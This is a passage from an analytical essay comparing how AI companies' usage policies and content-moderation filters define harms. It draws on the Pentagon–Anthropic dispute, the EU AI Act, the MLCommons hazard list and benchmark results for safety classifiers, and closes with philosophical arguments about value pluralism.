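The department did move its work to Anthropic's competitors. In April, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were calling small defence companies. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In October, the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

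This shows that a customer can replace a supplier within months, but not that the prohibited uses moved to another supplier. Anthropic had allowed most of the work it lost, such as analysing intelligence. In April the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department was using any frontier model in autonomous weapons. The department may never have intended to use AI for the two prohibited purposes, in which case Anthropic's limits prevented nothing. If it did intend to, it might now be secretly using a competitor's model for them.

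A proper test would require knowing whether the department asked another company for a use that Anthropic had refused, and whether that company agreed. Military secrecy makes both hard to discover. A police force that wanted facial recognition would be easier to study, because researchers could compare its purchasing records before and after a supplier banned that use.

Anthropic's refusal may have affected its competitors' rules as well as their sales. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms three days after its deal, amid intense public criticism, and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. A strict rule at one company can therefore give employees elsewhere a standard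 to demand from their own companies. The timing suggests this happened at OpenAI, though the company said it added the language to clarify its existing principles.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic says the supply risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its willingness to risk that loss is much better evidence of its values than its public policy was, since it had already given up most of the policy's restrictions for the Pentagon. Another company might hold the same values but decide it can't afford to put them in a contract.

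## How the categories were chosen

Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon is unusual evidence, because most rules never cause a company a loss that outsiders can see. The evidence about the other rules is a few research papers, changelogs and announcements, which show that many categories came from older lists, legislation or the practical needs of people who label data.

### OpenAI's first filter

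*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation filter. OpenAI chose five main categories, which were sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The filter had eight labels, one for each category and three more for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI has since added an "illicit" category and more subdivisions.

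The paper gives commercial and practical reasons for having a filter. Companies that provide models want to know that their models follow the rules, and customers may want to reduce "brand risk". Subcategories also reduced disagreement among the people labelling the data, so some boundaries may exist because labellers could apply them consistently, not because anyone thought the harms on either side were morally different.

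Markov and colleagues acknowledged an American slant in their categories. Much of their data came from a US context, they designed the categories to fit it, and only about 5% of the training samples weren't in English. They based one subcategory, sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, mainly on US law. They hoped the paper would encourage debate about the values behind moderation, but they didn't argue for their five categories over any others.

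Self-harm was hard to detect because it was rare, appearing in only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled. To get started, OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples, such as a forum post about a friend who had cut herself. It then tested filters on real traffic and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A filter trained on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, mostly meant to fix other weaknesses, raised the score only to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. A company that couldn't label its customers' messages would have found this category much harder to offer.

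### Categories borrowed from older lists

Later lists often drew on earlier ones. *BELLS-O* (2026), which evaluates moderation systems, uses 11 categories. Three come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the rest from a review of earlier taxonomies, including OpenAI's. Meta's categories for Llama Guard largely follow a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. If two lists agree because one borrowed from the other, their agreement is weak evidence that two groups independently judged the same harms serious.

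AI companies also inherited ideas from social media. Most public datasets of abusive language came from Twitter, and OpenAI found that its filter gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Anthropic's policy forbids "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a term that Facebook popularised in 2018 for networks of fake accounts. In June 2024 the policy's enforcer was a "Trust and Safety Team", the name platforms usually give their moderation departments.

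This inheritance may explain why the shortest filter lists concentrate on hate, insults and threats. Those are the main problems when strangers post public comments, but they may not be the main problems in a private conversation with a chatbot, where a user might become emotionally dependent on it.

### Changelogs and threat reports

OpenAI's changelog shows that its list of forbidden uses gradually replaced a system of approving individual products. Its 2021 guidelines described the kinds of application it would almost always approve and the kinds it disallowed. OpenAI dropped the requirement to wait for approval in October 2022 and the requirement to register applications that November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. It then relied on monitoring to find violations, and in February 2023 it merged its rules on applications and content into one policy. The changelog rarely gives reasons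 for the changes.

Anthropic explains more about how it chose its categories. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, its Safeguards team uses a "Unified Harm Framework" to think through a model's possible harmful effects when it designs the usage policy. The company also asks outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety to look for weaknesses in its rules.

Anthropic wrote some clauses in response to misuse it had caught. In August 2025 it linked a new section on hacking to its first threat report, from that March. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work by commercial spyware vendors and systems for monitoring dissidents. Four weeks later Anthropic announced a new policy, whose examples drew on misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

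Real cases are a better basis for a rule than speculation, but they show only the misuse a company detects. Anthropic also describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable, not typical. A company that bases its rules on such reports may focus too much on spies and too little on common harms that are hard to see in its logs.

New products also lead to new rules. Anthropic now requires that a qualified person be able to stop certain equipment that Claude controls, which would have made little sense for a text-only chatbot. Rijo notes that the same update removed automatically published content, such as AI-written news, from the list of uses that need human review and disclosure.

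Sometimes only a policy's wording changes. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 banned official police use with a few exceptions, such as accounting and searching for missing people. Anthropic replaced that text in 2025 and said the change didn't alter what was allowed. Someone comparing the two versions could easily have inferred that Anthropic's attitude to the police had changed. The 2024 version also banned "academic dishonesty" by name, as OpenAI's policy still does. Anthropic has since dropped the phrase but still bans much of the same conduct.

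### Public consultations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how AI models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The two organizations wanted the public to write a constitution, a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training.

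The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a model's constitution couldn't give it that ability.

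The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even though about three quarters of all participants agree. The researchers kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree at equal rates.

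*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not block one. The high threshold also removed the most divisive statements. If Americans were evenly split on whether a chatbot should write erotica, no principle on either side could have passed, so this method is poorly suited to the cases where companies differ.

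About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It also more readily answered some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

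The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company took a principle on disability rights from the public's constitution and added it to the one it used for Claude 3.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people from around the world, who ranked possible answers to prompts about contested values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and revised some passages where people's views differed from it.

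Both consultations were about how a model should answer, not what users may do with it, and the companies decided which suggestions to adopt. The consultations are therefore very weak evidence that the public supports any particular ban in a usage policy.

### Clauses copied from European law

Legislation has influenced usage policies much more visibly. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, and most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* summarises them for customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies contain close equivalents of several of these bans.

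| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same | Banned everywhere, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context | Bans classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | Bans scoring trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent" |
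| Predicting crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned if based solely on profiling or personal traits | Bans predictive policing |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, union membership and other listed traits | Bans "inferring sensitive attributes" | Bans inferring the same listed traits |

The wording and dates of the companies' policies make it very unlikely that their overlap with the EU's AI Act is a coincidence. Anthropic's clause on biometric data lists the same traits as the Act, in the same order. One of them is trade union membership, which an American company would be unlikely to single out unprompted. The clause was in Anthropic's policy by June 2024, three months after the European Parliament approved the Act. That policy also prohibited exploiting people because of their "age, disability or a specific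 social or economic situation", a phrase that is also in the Act. OpenAI updated its policy to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 of the Act began to apply.

The companies didn't copy the law exactly. Taken literally, OpenAI's rule on social scoring covers a manager who asks ChatGPT to help assess how well an employee cooperates with colleagues, although the Act would allow this if the employee were treated fairly. Anthropic's rule on emotions covers a shop that infers its customers' emotions from their faces, which Article 5 doesn't ban. Anthropic's clause on social scoring is looser than the Act in one respect, because it makes an exception for people who have been notified or have consented, and the Act doesn't.

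Both companies apply these clauses worldwide, so an employer in Texas has to follow rules that legislators in Brussels wrote. This doesn't necessarily mean the companies share those legislators' values, since one global policy is simpler to write and enforce than a separate one for each region.

The companies also didn't have to copy the clauses. Klyman points out that the Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but doesn't require them to restrict particular uses. Google has to obey Article 5 too, yet its policy has no specific clause on social scoring or inferring emotions. Its general ban on illegal activity covers both wherever they are illegal, so we can infer little about Google's view of these practices from the missing clauses.

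### How much companies explain

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they disclose. Klyman reports that in the index's first edition, in 2023, all ten developers disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

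The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 for the companies scored in 2024, partly because the criteria were stricter. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and SpaceXSI 14. These totals are a poor measure of how well a company explains its usage policy, because most of the points concern other matters, such as training data and computing power. A company can also tell a suspended user which rule they broke without explaining why the rule exists.

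### Five other explanations to check

Because companies explain so little, readers have to consider other causes before treating a difference between two lists as a difference in values. The law may require a rule, or a company may want to avoid lawsuits and scandals. Two companies' customers may want different things. A company's classifier may be unable to detect the harm. The difference may also be an accident of drafting, as when a company reuses an old list. The table applies these five explanations to two differences.

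| Explanation | Amazon has no self-harm label | OpenAI bans honest campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Unlikely: recent laws make a label more useful | Unlikely: US law protects most campaigning |
| Liability | Possible, but competitors accept the risk | Plausible, mainly as fear of scandal |
| Customers | Possible, but Microsoft sells to similar ones | Plausible: the ban costs little business |
| Detection | Possible at first, weak now | Unlikely: the ban is hard to enforce |
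| Drafting | Likely | Very unlikely |

### Amazon's missing label

New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, which gives Amazon's customers a reason to want a self-harm label. Amazon might fear blame if its filter missed someone in danger, but OpenAI and Microsoft have accepted that risk. Many companies use Bedrock for internal tools where self-harm rarely comes up, but the same is true of Microsoft's platform, which has the label.

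The difficulty of detection is a better explanation, because self-harm content is rare and OpenAI needed a lot of real traffic to recognise it well. But OpenAI had largely solved that problem by 2022. Amazon's image-moderation service, Rekognition, also has a label for self-harm, so Amazon evidently thinks some customers want to find such content.

The lack of a self-harm label in Amazon's Bedrock filter seems most likely to come from how the list was drafted. Amazon's older text service, Comprehend, has labels for hate speech, insults, sexual content and violence but none for self-harm. Bedrock's list is much the same, with misconduct added. Amazon may have carried the gap over from a tool designed for online comments. It hasn't published its reasons, so this is an inference, but the missing label is very weak evidence that Amazon cares less about suicide than Microsoft does.

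### OpenAI's campaigning ban

OpenAI's ban on campaigning is clearly deliberate. The company has kept it through three policy updates since the start of 2025 and defines it on a separate help page. US law doesn't require the ban for honest messages. The ban also isn't easy for a classifier to enforce, because it couldn't tell a permitted speech from a forbidden mass email by the text alone.

Concerns about liability and customers are harder to rule out as reasons for OpenAI's ban on campaigning. A news story about voters receiving propaganda written by ChatGPT would embarrass OpenAI even if every word of the propaganda were true. Campaigns are also a small market compared with ordinary businesses, so OpenAI loses little revenue by turning them away. But Anthropic and Google face similar risks and still allow honest campaigning.

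OpenAI's stated reason is that it is unsure how persuasive its tools might be. This suggests a sixth possibility, that the companies disagree about facts. Two companies could care equally about voters' independence but disagree about how easily AI can manipulate people.

A company's values affect how much evidence it needs before it lifts a ban. Anthropic dropped a similar ban that it had adopted for a similar reason, while OpenAI has kept its own. This is moderate evidence that OpenAI puts more weight on caution and less on political expression, but how much fear of bad publicity contributed can't be determined from the public record. Internal records of the decision would help, as would a public statement of what evidence would persuade OpenAI to drop the ban.

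### Whether companies have values at all

Some people would reject this exercise because they think companies have interests rather than values. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that only people can have responsibilities, and that executives should serve the company's owners within the law and basic ethical custom. On this view, a ban on hate speech is a product feature rather than an expression of values the company holds.

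OpenAI's newest group of rules forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models. OpenAI explains that the new models could gain capabilities without the matching safeguards. But the ban doesn't cover a model that isn't a substitute for OpenAI's products, even if that model has no safeguards. If safety were the only reason for the ban, OpenAI would have little reason to limit it to competitors.

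A rule can express a value whatever its motive. A restaurant owner who bans smoking only to attract families has still put clean air ahead of smokers' freedom, and customers must follow the rule either way. Similarly, Anthropic's ban on erotica favours some interests over a novelist's, even if its only purpose is to please corporate customers. People can ask whether the ban is justified without knowing Anthropic employees' views on sex.

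This reply works for judging a rule but not for predicting how long it will last. If a company bans something only because the ban is profitable, it will probably drop the ban when the market changes. Predicting that requires knowing the company's motive, and the best evidence of motive is what the company does when the rule costs it money. Anthropic's two limits on military use have been tested this way, but OpenAI's ban on campaigning hasn't, as far as outsiders can tell.

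Friedman's premise is also disputable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have aims of its own if it has stable procedures for forming and acting on them. Its official position can even differ from most members' views. A usage policy that a team revises every year, and that binds sales staff as well as customers, might count as part of such a procedure. A list that a company copied from an older product and never reconsidered would be much weaker evidence of an aim.

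## Shared lists, custom rules and the cost of mismatch

A company that doesn't want to write its own list of harms can adopt a shared one. The main shared list comes from MLCommons, a consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware. Some developers have instead built filters that apply whatever policy the customer writes.

### The MLCommons hazard list

MLCommons set up a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023, and more than 100 people typically joined its weekly meetings. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) presented the group's first list. Its authors included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, and academics such as Kevin Klyman, who also surveyed 30 developers' usage policies.

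The list had 13 categories, and the benchmark tested seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The other six were specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. The first tests therefore mostly covered harms that nearly every company forbids. They consisted of 43,090 prompts and assumed an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using this version to judge whether a real system was safe.

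The first full version, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 categories and more than 24,000 prompts, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Elections were now part of the specialised advice category, alongside finance, health and law. MLCommons added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Its draft benchmark for prompt attacks, or jailbreaks, uses the same hazard list.

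### Who uses the list and what it leaves out

Meta's Llama Guard 3 adopted all 13 original categories and added one for code interpreter abuse, and Llama Guard 4 kept all 14. MLCommons used a version of Llama Guard adapted to its list to grade the models' answers in its first benchmark, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). Sharing a list makes such reuse easy, but it also means that the benchmark can miss the same harms as the filter.

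Researchers have adopted the list too. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 12-category version to organise 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. The paper describes the list as a reference point for several leading laboratories but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. Adopters don't all use the same version. The crosswalk in *Hazard reference*, documentation from the software company Akka, treats elections as a separate hazard, as Llama Guard 4 does.

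The common list hasn't replaced the others. By December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) had counted more than 1,600 risks from 65 published frameworks.

MLCommons concentrates on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions, according to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. This focus makes agreement easier but leaves out much of what companies disagree about. As Abdelnasser and colleagues summarise them, the 12 definitions don't mention political campaigning, cheating at school, gambling, police surveillance, or insults unrelated to a protected characteristic. All 12 also describe the model's response, so they can't be used to set a rule about the user's purpose or to identify a child who discloses abuse.

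The list's hazards include some legal content, such as unqualified medical or financial advice and sexual content that involves no crime.

### What it costs to translate between lists

When researchers compare filters, the way they match the filters' categories can affect the results as much as the filters do. Chua, Tan and colleagues faced this problem in *Lost in Localization* (2025), which tested 13 filters for Singapore's government technology agency. Their benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 texts in Singlish, the local English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its taxonomy has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and all other misconduct.

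Eleven of the filters had their own categories to match to the Singaporean taxonomy. Of the other two, WildGuard only judges whether a text is harmful, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard could read the taxonomy directly. Some matches were easy, but four of Llama Guard's 13 original categories, including privacy and elections, matched nothing in the taxonomy. Amazon's misconduct category matched both levels of the Singaporean misconduct category, while OpenAI's "illicit" matched only the level for illegal acts. The match between Amazon's and OpenAI's categories, which raised the overlap between the two companies' lists, is therefore only partial here.

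Chua and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine a filter's precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either part is low. A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 of only 0.18. These are some of the scores for Singlish:

| Filter | Hate, milder level | Insults | Violence | Illegal misconduct |
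|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.712 | 0.298 | 0.562 | 0.285 |
| Microsoft | 0.244 | 0.440 | 0.652 | 0.016 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.485 | 0.517 | 0.579 | 0.141 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0.257 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.361 | 0.401 | 0.594 | 0.387 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.601 | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.355 |

The two lowest scores mostly reflect poor matches between categories. Microsoft has no category for general crime, so Chua and colleagues matched its violence category to illegal misconduct, most of which isn't violent. Llama Guard's only match for insults was defamation, which doesn't cover calling someone stupid. Neither score shows that the filter is bad at its intended job.

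The mapping between the lists also reflects a judgment about values. RabakBench bases its protected characteristics on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which don't include sexual orientation. It therefore classes an anti-gay slur as an insult, while OpenAI's definition makes it hate. A filter that follows OpenAI's definition perfectly would put the slur in the wrong category by RabakBench's labels.

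Chua and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also scoring whether a filter flagged a text under any matched category. On this measure, Qwen3Guard averaged 0.823 across the four languages, gpt-oss-safeguard 0.817, OpenAI's moderation filter 0.511 and Amazon's 0.215. But Amazon's filter scored 0.665 in Singlish and less than 0.01 in Chinese and Tamil, so its low average is mainly due to language.

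RabakBench is harder for some filters than for others because about a fifth of its texts came from a process designed to fool five particular filters, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. The labels also have problems. Chua and colleagues describe "jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's metro, as a common expression of frustration that filters wrongly flag as self-harm, but their labelling instructions use a sentence containing the phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. The results also include a self-harm score for Amazon, although the crosswalk matches none of Amazon's categories to self-harm.

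Retraining filters on a shared list measures the effect of mismatch more directly. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged nine datasets into one with 32,460 samples and 15 harm categories. They first had three language models relabel every sample, then sent the 38% with conflicting labels to human judges.

Before retraining, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.699 for recognising unsafe samples but averaged only 0.039 for naming the category. Retraining on the shared list raised its category average to 0.688 and Qwen3Guard's from 0.266 to 0.705. The filters could evidently learn the categories, so unfamiliar labels probably explain much of their earlier failure. But when Mo and colleagues tested retrained filters on two datasets kept out of training, Llama Guard's category average was only 0.289, which shows that part of what it had learned was specific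 to the training datasets.

Disagreement about what counts as harmful is harder to fix than disagreement about labels. When Alibaba's safety researchers relabelled data from many sources for the filter described in Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), some samples switched between safe and unsafe. The researchers discarded some of these samples, amounting to about 10% of the data. This made the filter's standard more consistent, but it also removed examples of the cases on which the sources disagreed.

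### Testing filters against platforms' own rules

A business that buys a filter usually wants to enforce its own rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well filters do this, using more than 150 policies from platforms, employers, regulators and professional bodies. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models with weak safeguards write texts that broke each one. They then rewrote each text into a harmless version on the same topic, so a filter couldn't succeed just by spotting keywords.

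The 19 filters tested had an average F1 of 0.715 on Instagram's hate speech rules but only 0.273 on its identity misrepresentation rules. The gap is unsurprising, since nearly every filter has a category for hate and the main ones have none specifically for impersonation. Across social media as a whole, precision averaged 0.701 and recall 0.479. The filters therefore missed more than half of the violations on average, which would be expected if many rules had no matching category. Microsoft's filter scored zero on rules about finance, which its four categories don't cover, while a small filter from IBM scored 0.904.

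Llama Guard is a poor substitute for Instagram's own rules, even though Meta owns both, which should give the filter an advantage. Its average F1 on Instagram rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, with the biggest gains in categories such as misinformation. Its score for hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 0.777 to 0.734.

These tests use invented examples, so the scores don't show how often each filter would fail on real posts. Most of the policies in the tests come from Western institutions and global platforms.

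### Qwen's strict and loose modes

The Qwen team tried to account for disagreement by giving its filter, Qwen3Guard, a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using disagreement between models, rather than direct human choice, to identify controversial texts. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged more than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and texts on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. The team later used a larger model to reduce labelling errors. The controversial label therefore identifies texts near the filter's own line between safe and unsafe. These probably include many that people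 would argue about, but a text can be hard to classify without being morally contested.

The two modes perform very differently depending on who marked the test. These are F1 scores for prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset and from the dataset that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation paper:

| Filter | NVIDIA's dataset | OpenAI's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.914 | 0.688 |
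| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| WildGuard | 0.894 | 0.721 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.703 | 0.821 |

Qwen's strict mode performs far better than Google's ShieldGemma on NVIDIA's dataset but worse on OpenAI's. The filters are the same in both tests, but NVIDIA labels more borderline prompts as unsafe than OpenAI does.

The Qwen team reports an average of 0.900 across seven English prompt benchmarks, higher than every rival, using whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. Strict mode alone averages 0.862 and loose mode alone 0.863, both slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a filter unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Picking the mode after seeing the scores favors Qwen's filter, although a customer who knows its own policy could often pick the right mode in advance.

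Some of the disagreement is about how to handle prompts rather than what is harmful. The Qwen team found that datasets conflict more over prompts than over responses. It suggests that some developers let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others block it. Two such developers could agree completely about which answers are acceptable.

Qwen's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts produced the largest gaps between companies' filters. Qwen3Guard scored 0.886 in strict mode and 0.723 in loose mode, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.189. Meta didn't train Llama Guard 4 to enforce Qwen's definition of political harm, so its low score isn't necessarily a fault.

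### Filters that apply the customer's policy

If every customer has different rules, a developer can leave the list out of the filter and let the customer supply it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that work this way. The customer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the text. The customer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model.

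In OpenAI's hardest test, each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model. This is a strict measure, because errors on individual policies add up. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, but if there were seven, a filter that was right 90% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time. Both models had an F1 of 0.829 on OpenAI's 2022 dataset, but OpenAI created both that dataset and the policies they applied.

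OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. The model's written reasoning may also misstate the policy. The Singaporean results show that a model given a policy may still apply it poorly. gpt-oss-safeguard received the exact taxonomy that Chua and colleagues used for marking, but scored only 0.191 on the more severe level of hate and 0.143 on misconduct that is socially unacceptable but legal.

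IBM has tried to make the policies themselves more precise. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers a template in which an organisation states, for each risk, what a reply must not contain, what it may contain and how the model should decline. One example policy, for places where adults may drink, forbids helping minors to get alcohol, while another, for places where alcohol is illegal, forbids even recipes that contain it. Software can turn either policy into training data, or a separate filter can check replies against it.

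Six people at IBM, including lawyers and engineers, tested the template on 102 draft policies. Five debated the drafts, and the sixth, who had authority in the organisation, decided which to accept. They ended up with 80, mostly by merging duplicates, though the sixth person rejected some because the risk didn't seem worth preventing. Baracaldo and colleagues found the process workable but give no figures for how accurately models follow the finished policies.

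inclusionAI's *SingGuard*, a 2026 filter from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, accepts policies for images as well as text. A customer's policy completely replaces the default categories. If the customer forgets to include self-harm, SingGuard should treat a message encouraging suicide as safe. inclusionAI reports the best average results across six groups of benchmarks, but those averages can't show how well the filter would apply a policy that a particular customer invents.

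Customers make most of the value choices in these filters. IBM, for example, states that it doesn't endorse its sample policies. A publisher can allow erotica and a school can block it, but a government can also set the filter to flag criticism of its president.

The developer keeps some influence. Many customers will probably use the default policy, and SingGuard's default includes "political advocacy", which would cover the council candidate's honest message about a bus route. Written policies also contain vague words. If a customer bans "disrespectful" remarks about religion, the model's training will affect whether it flags a joke about a bishop. OpenAI's usage policy also still applies to anyone who uses gpt-oss-safeguard.

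### A shared vocabulary or shared rules

Companies share a vocabulary if they use the same names and definitions for harms, and they share rules if they allow and forbid the same things. If the publisher and the school both used MLCommons' definition of sexual content, they would share a vocabulary but not a rule. OpenAI's and Singapore's taxonomies share a rule on anti-gay slurs without sharing a vocabulary, since both cover the slurs but under different names.

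A shared vocabulary would remove much of the work of translating between companies' lists without requiring the companies to agree about erotica or campaigning. The Alibaba researchers' design allows for this by separating what a text implies from what a product wants to block. IBM's template has a similar benefit, because software can compare two policies and report where one permits what the other forbids. Baracaldo and colleagues still recommend that experts check the results.

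Choosing the vocabulary also involves values, although less obviously. If companies all adopted MLCommons' list, they would have a precise term for defamation but none for political persuasion, so their treatment of defamation would be easier to measure and compare. Broad categories can also hide disagreements. MLCommons has 12 categories, while the AIR 2024 study used 314 specific risks to describe what policies and regulations cover.

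MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* contains both a list of hazards and guidelines for deciding whether a model's response is "violating". A company that lets adults request erotica could use the standard's definition of sexual content in its filter, but its model would presumably score lower on the benchmark for doing what the company intended.

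## Healthy pluralism or a failure to coordinate

Companies could all adopt MLCommons' definition of sexual content and still disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica. A pluralist thinks that several incompatible rules can each be reasonable, so such differences are acceptable or even good. A critic might call them a coordination failure, meaning that everyone is worse off than if the companies had agreed on a rule or standard. Each description fits some of the differences between the lists.

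### Plural values and reasonable disagreement

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that there are many genuine human values and that people can't fully realise all of them at once. Liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice. These values can't be measured in a common unit, so two people who know all the facts may choose differently without either making a mistake. One company might put a candidate's freedom to campaign ahead of protecting voters from manipulation, and another might do the reverse.

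Berlin thought that human beings share some values and that some conduct can't be justified by any of them. He was therefore not a relativist, and a company can't use his view to justify tolerating the sexual exploitation of children.

The American philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion in *Political Liberalism* (1993) without assuming that values really are plural. He argued that free people will go on disagreeing even if they all reason carefully and in good faith. The evidence on hard questions is often mixed, as it is on AI and political persuasion, and many moral concepts are vague at the edges, as "cruelty" to animals is. People also weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences affect their judgment.

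Rawls wrote about what a state may force on its citizens, but his argument extends fairly naturally to a rule that every company adopts about what it won't sell. If reasonable people disagree about erotica, a single rule imposes on some of them an answer they could reasonably reject.

Differences between companies' lists can cause harm even when the disagreement behind them is reasonable. People can reasonably prefer driving on the left or on the right, for example, but each country has to pick one side.

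### Content cartels

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned about the opposite danger, too much agreement, in an essay on social media, *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). Douek uses the term "content cartels" for platforms that work together to remove posts or users without adequate oversight. The model for this cooperation was PhotoDNA, a 2009 tool that recognises copies of known child abuse images by a kind of digital fingerprint. Almost everyone agreed on what these images were and how harmful they were. In 2016, after European legislators threatened them with new laws, the large platforms announced a similar database for terrorist content, which is much harder to define. By 2020 politicians and researchers wanted the same kind of cooperation on disinformation and hate speech.

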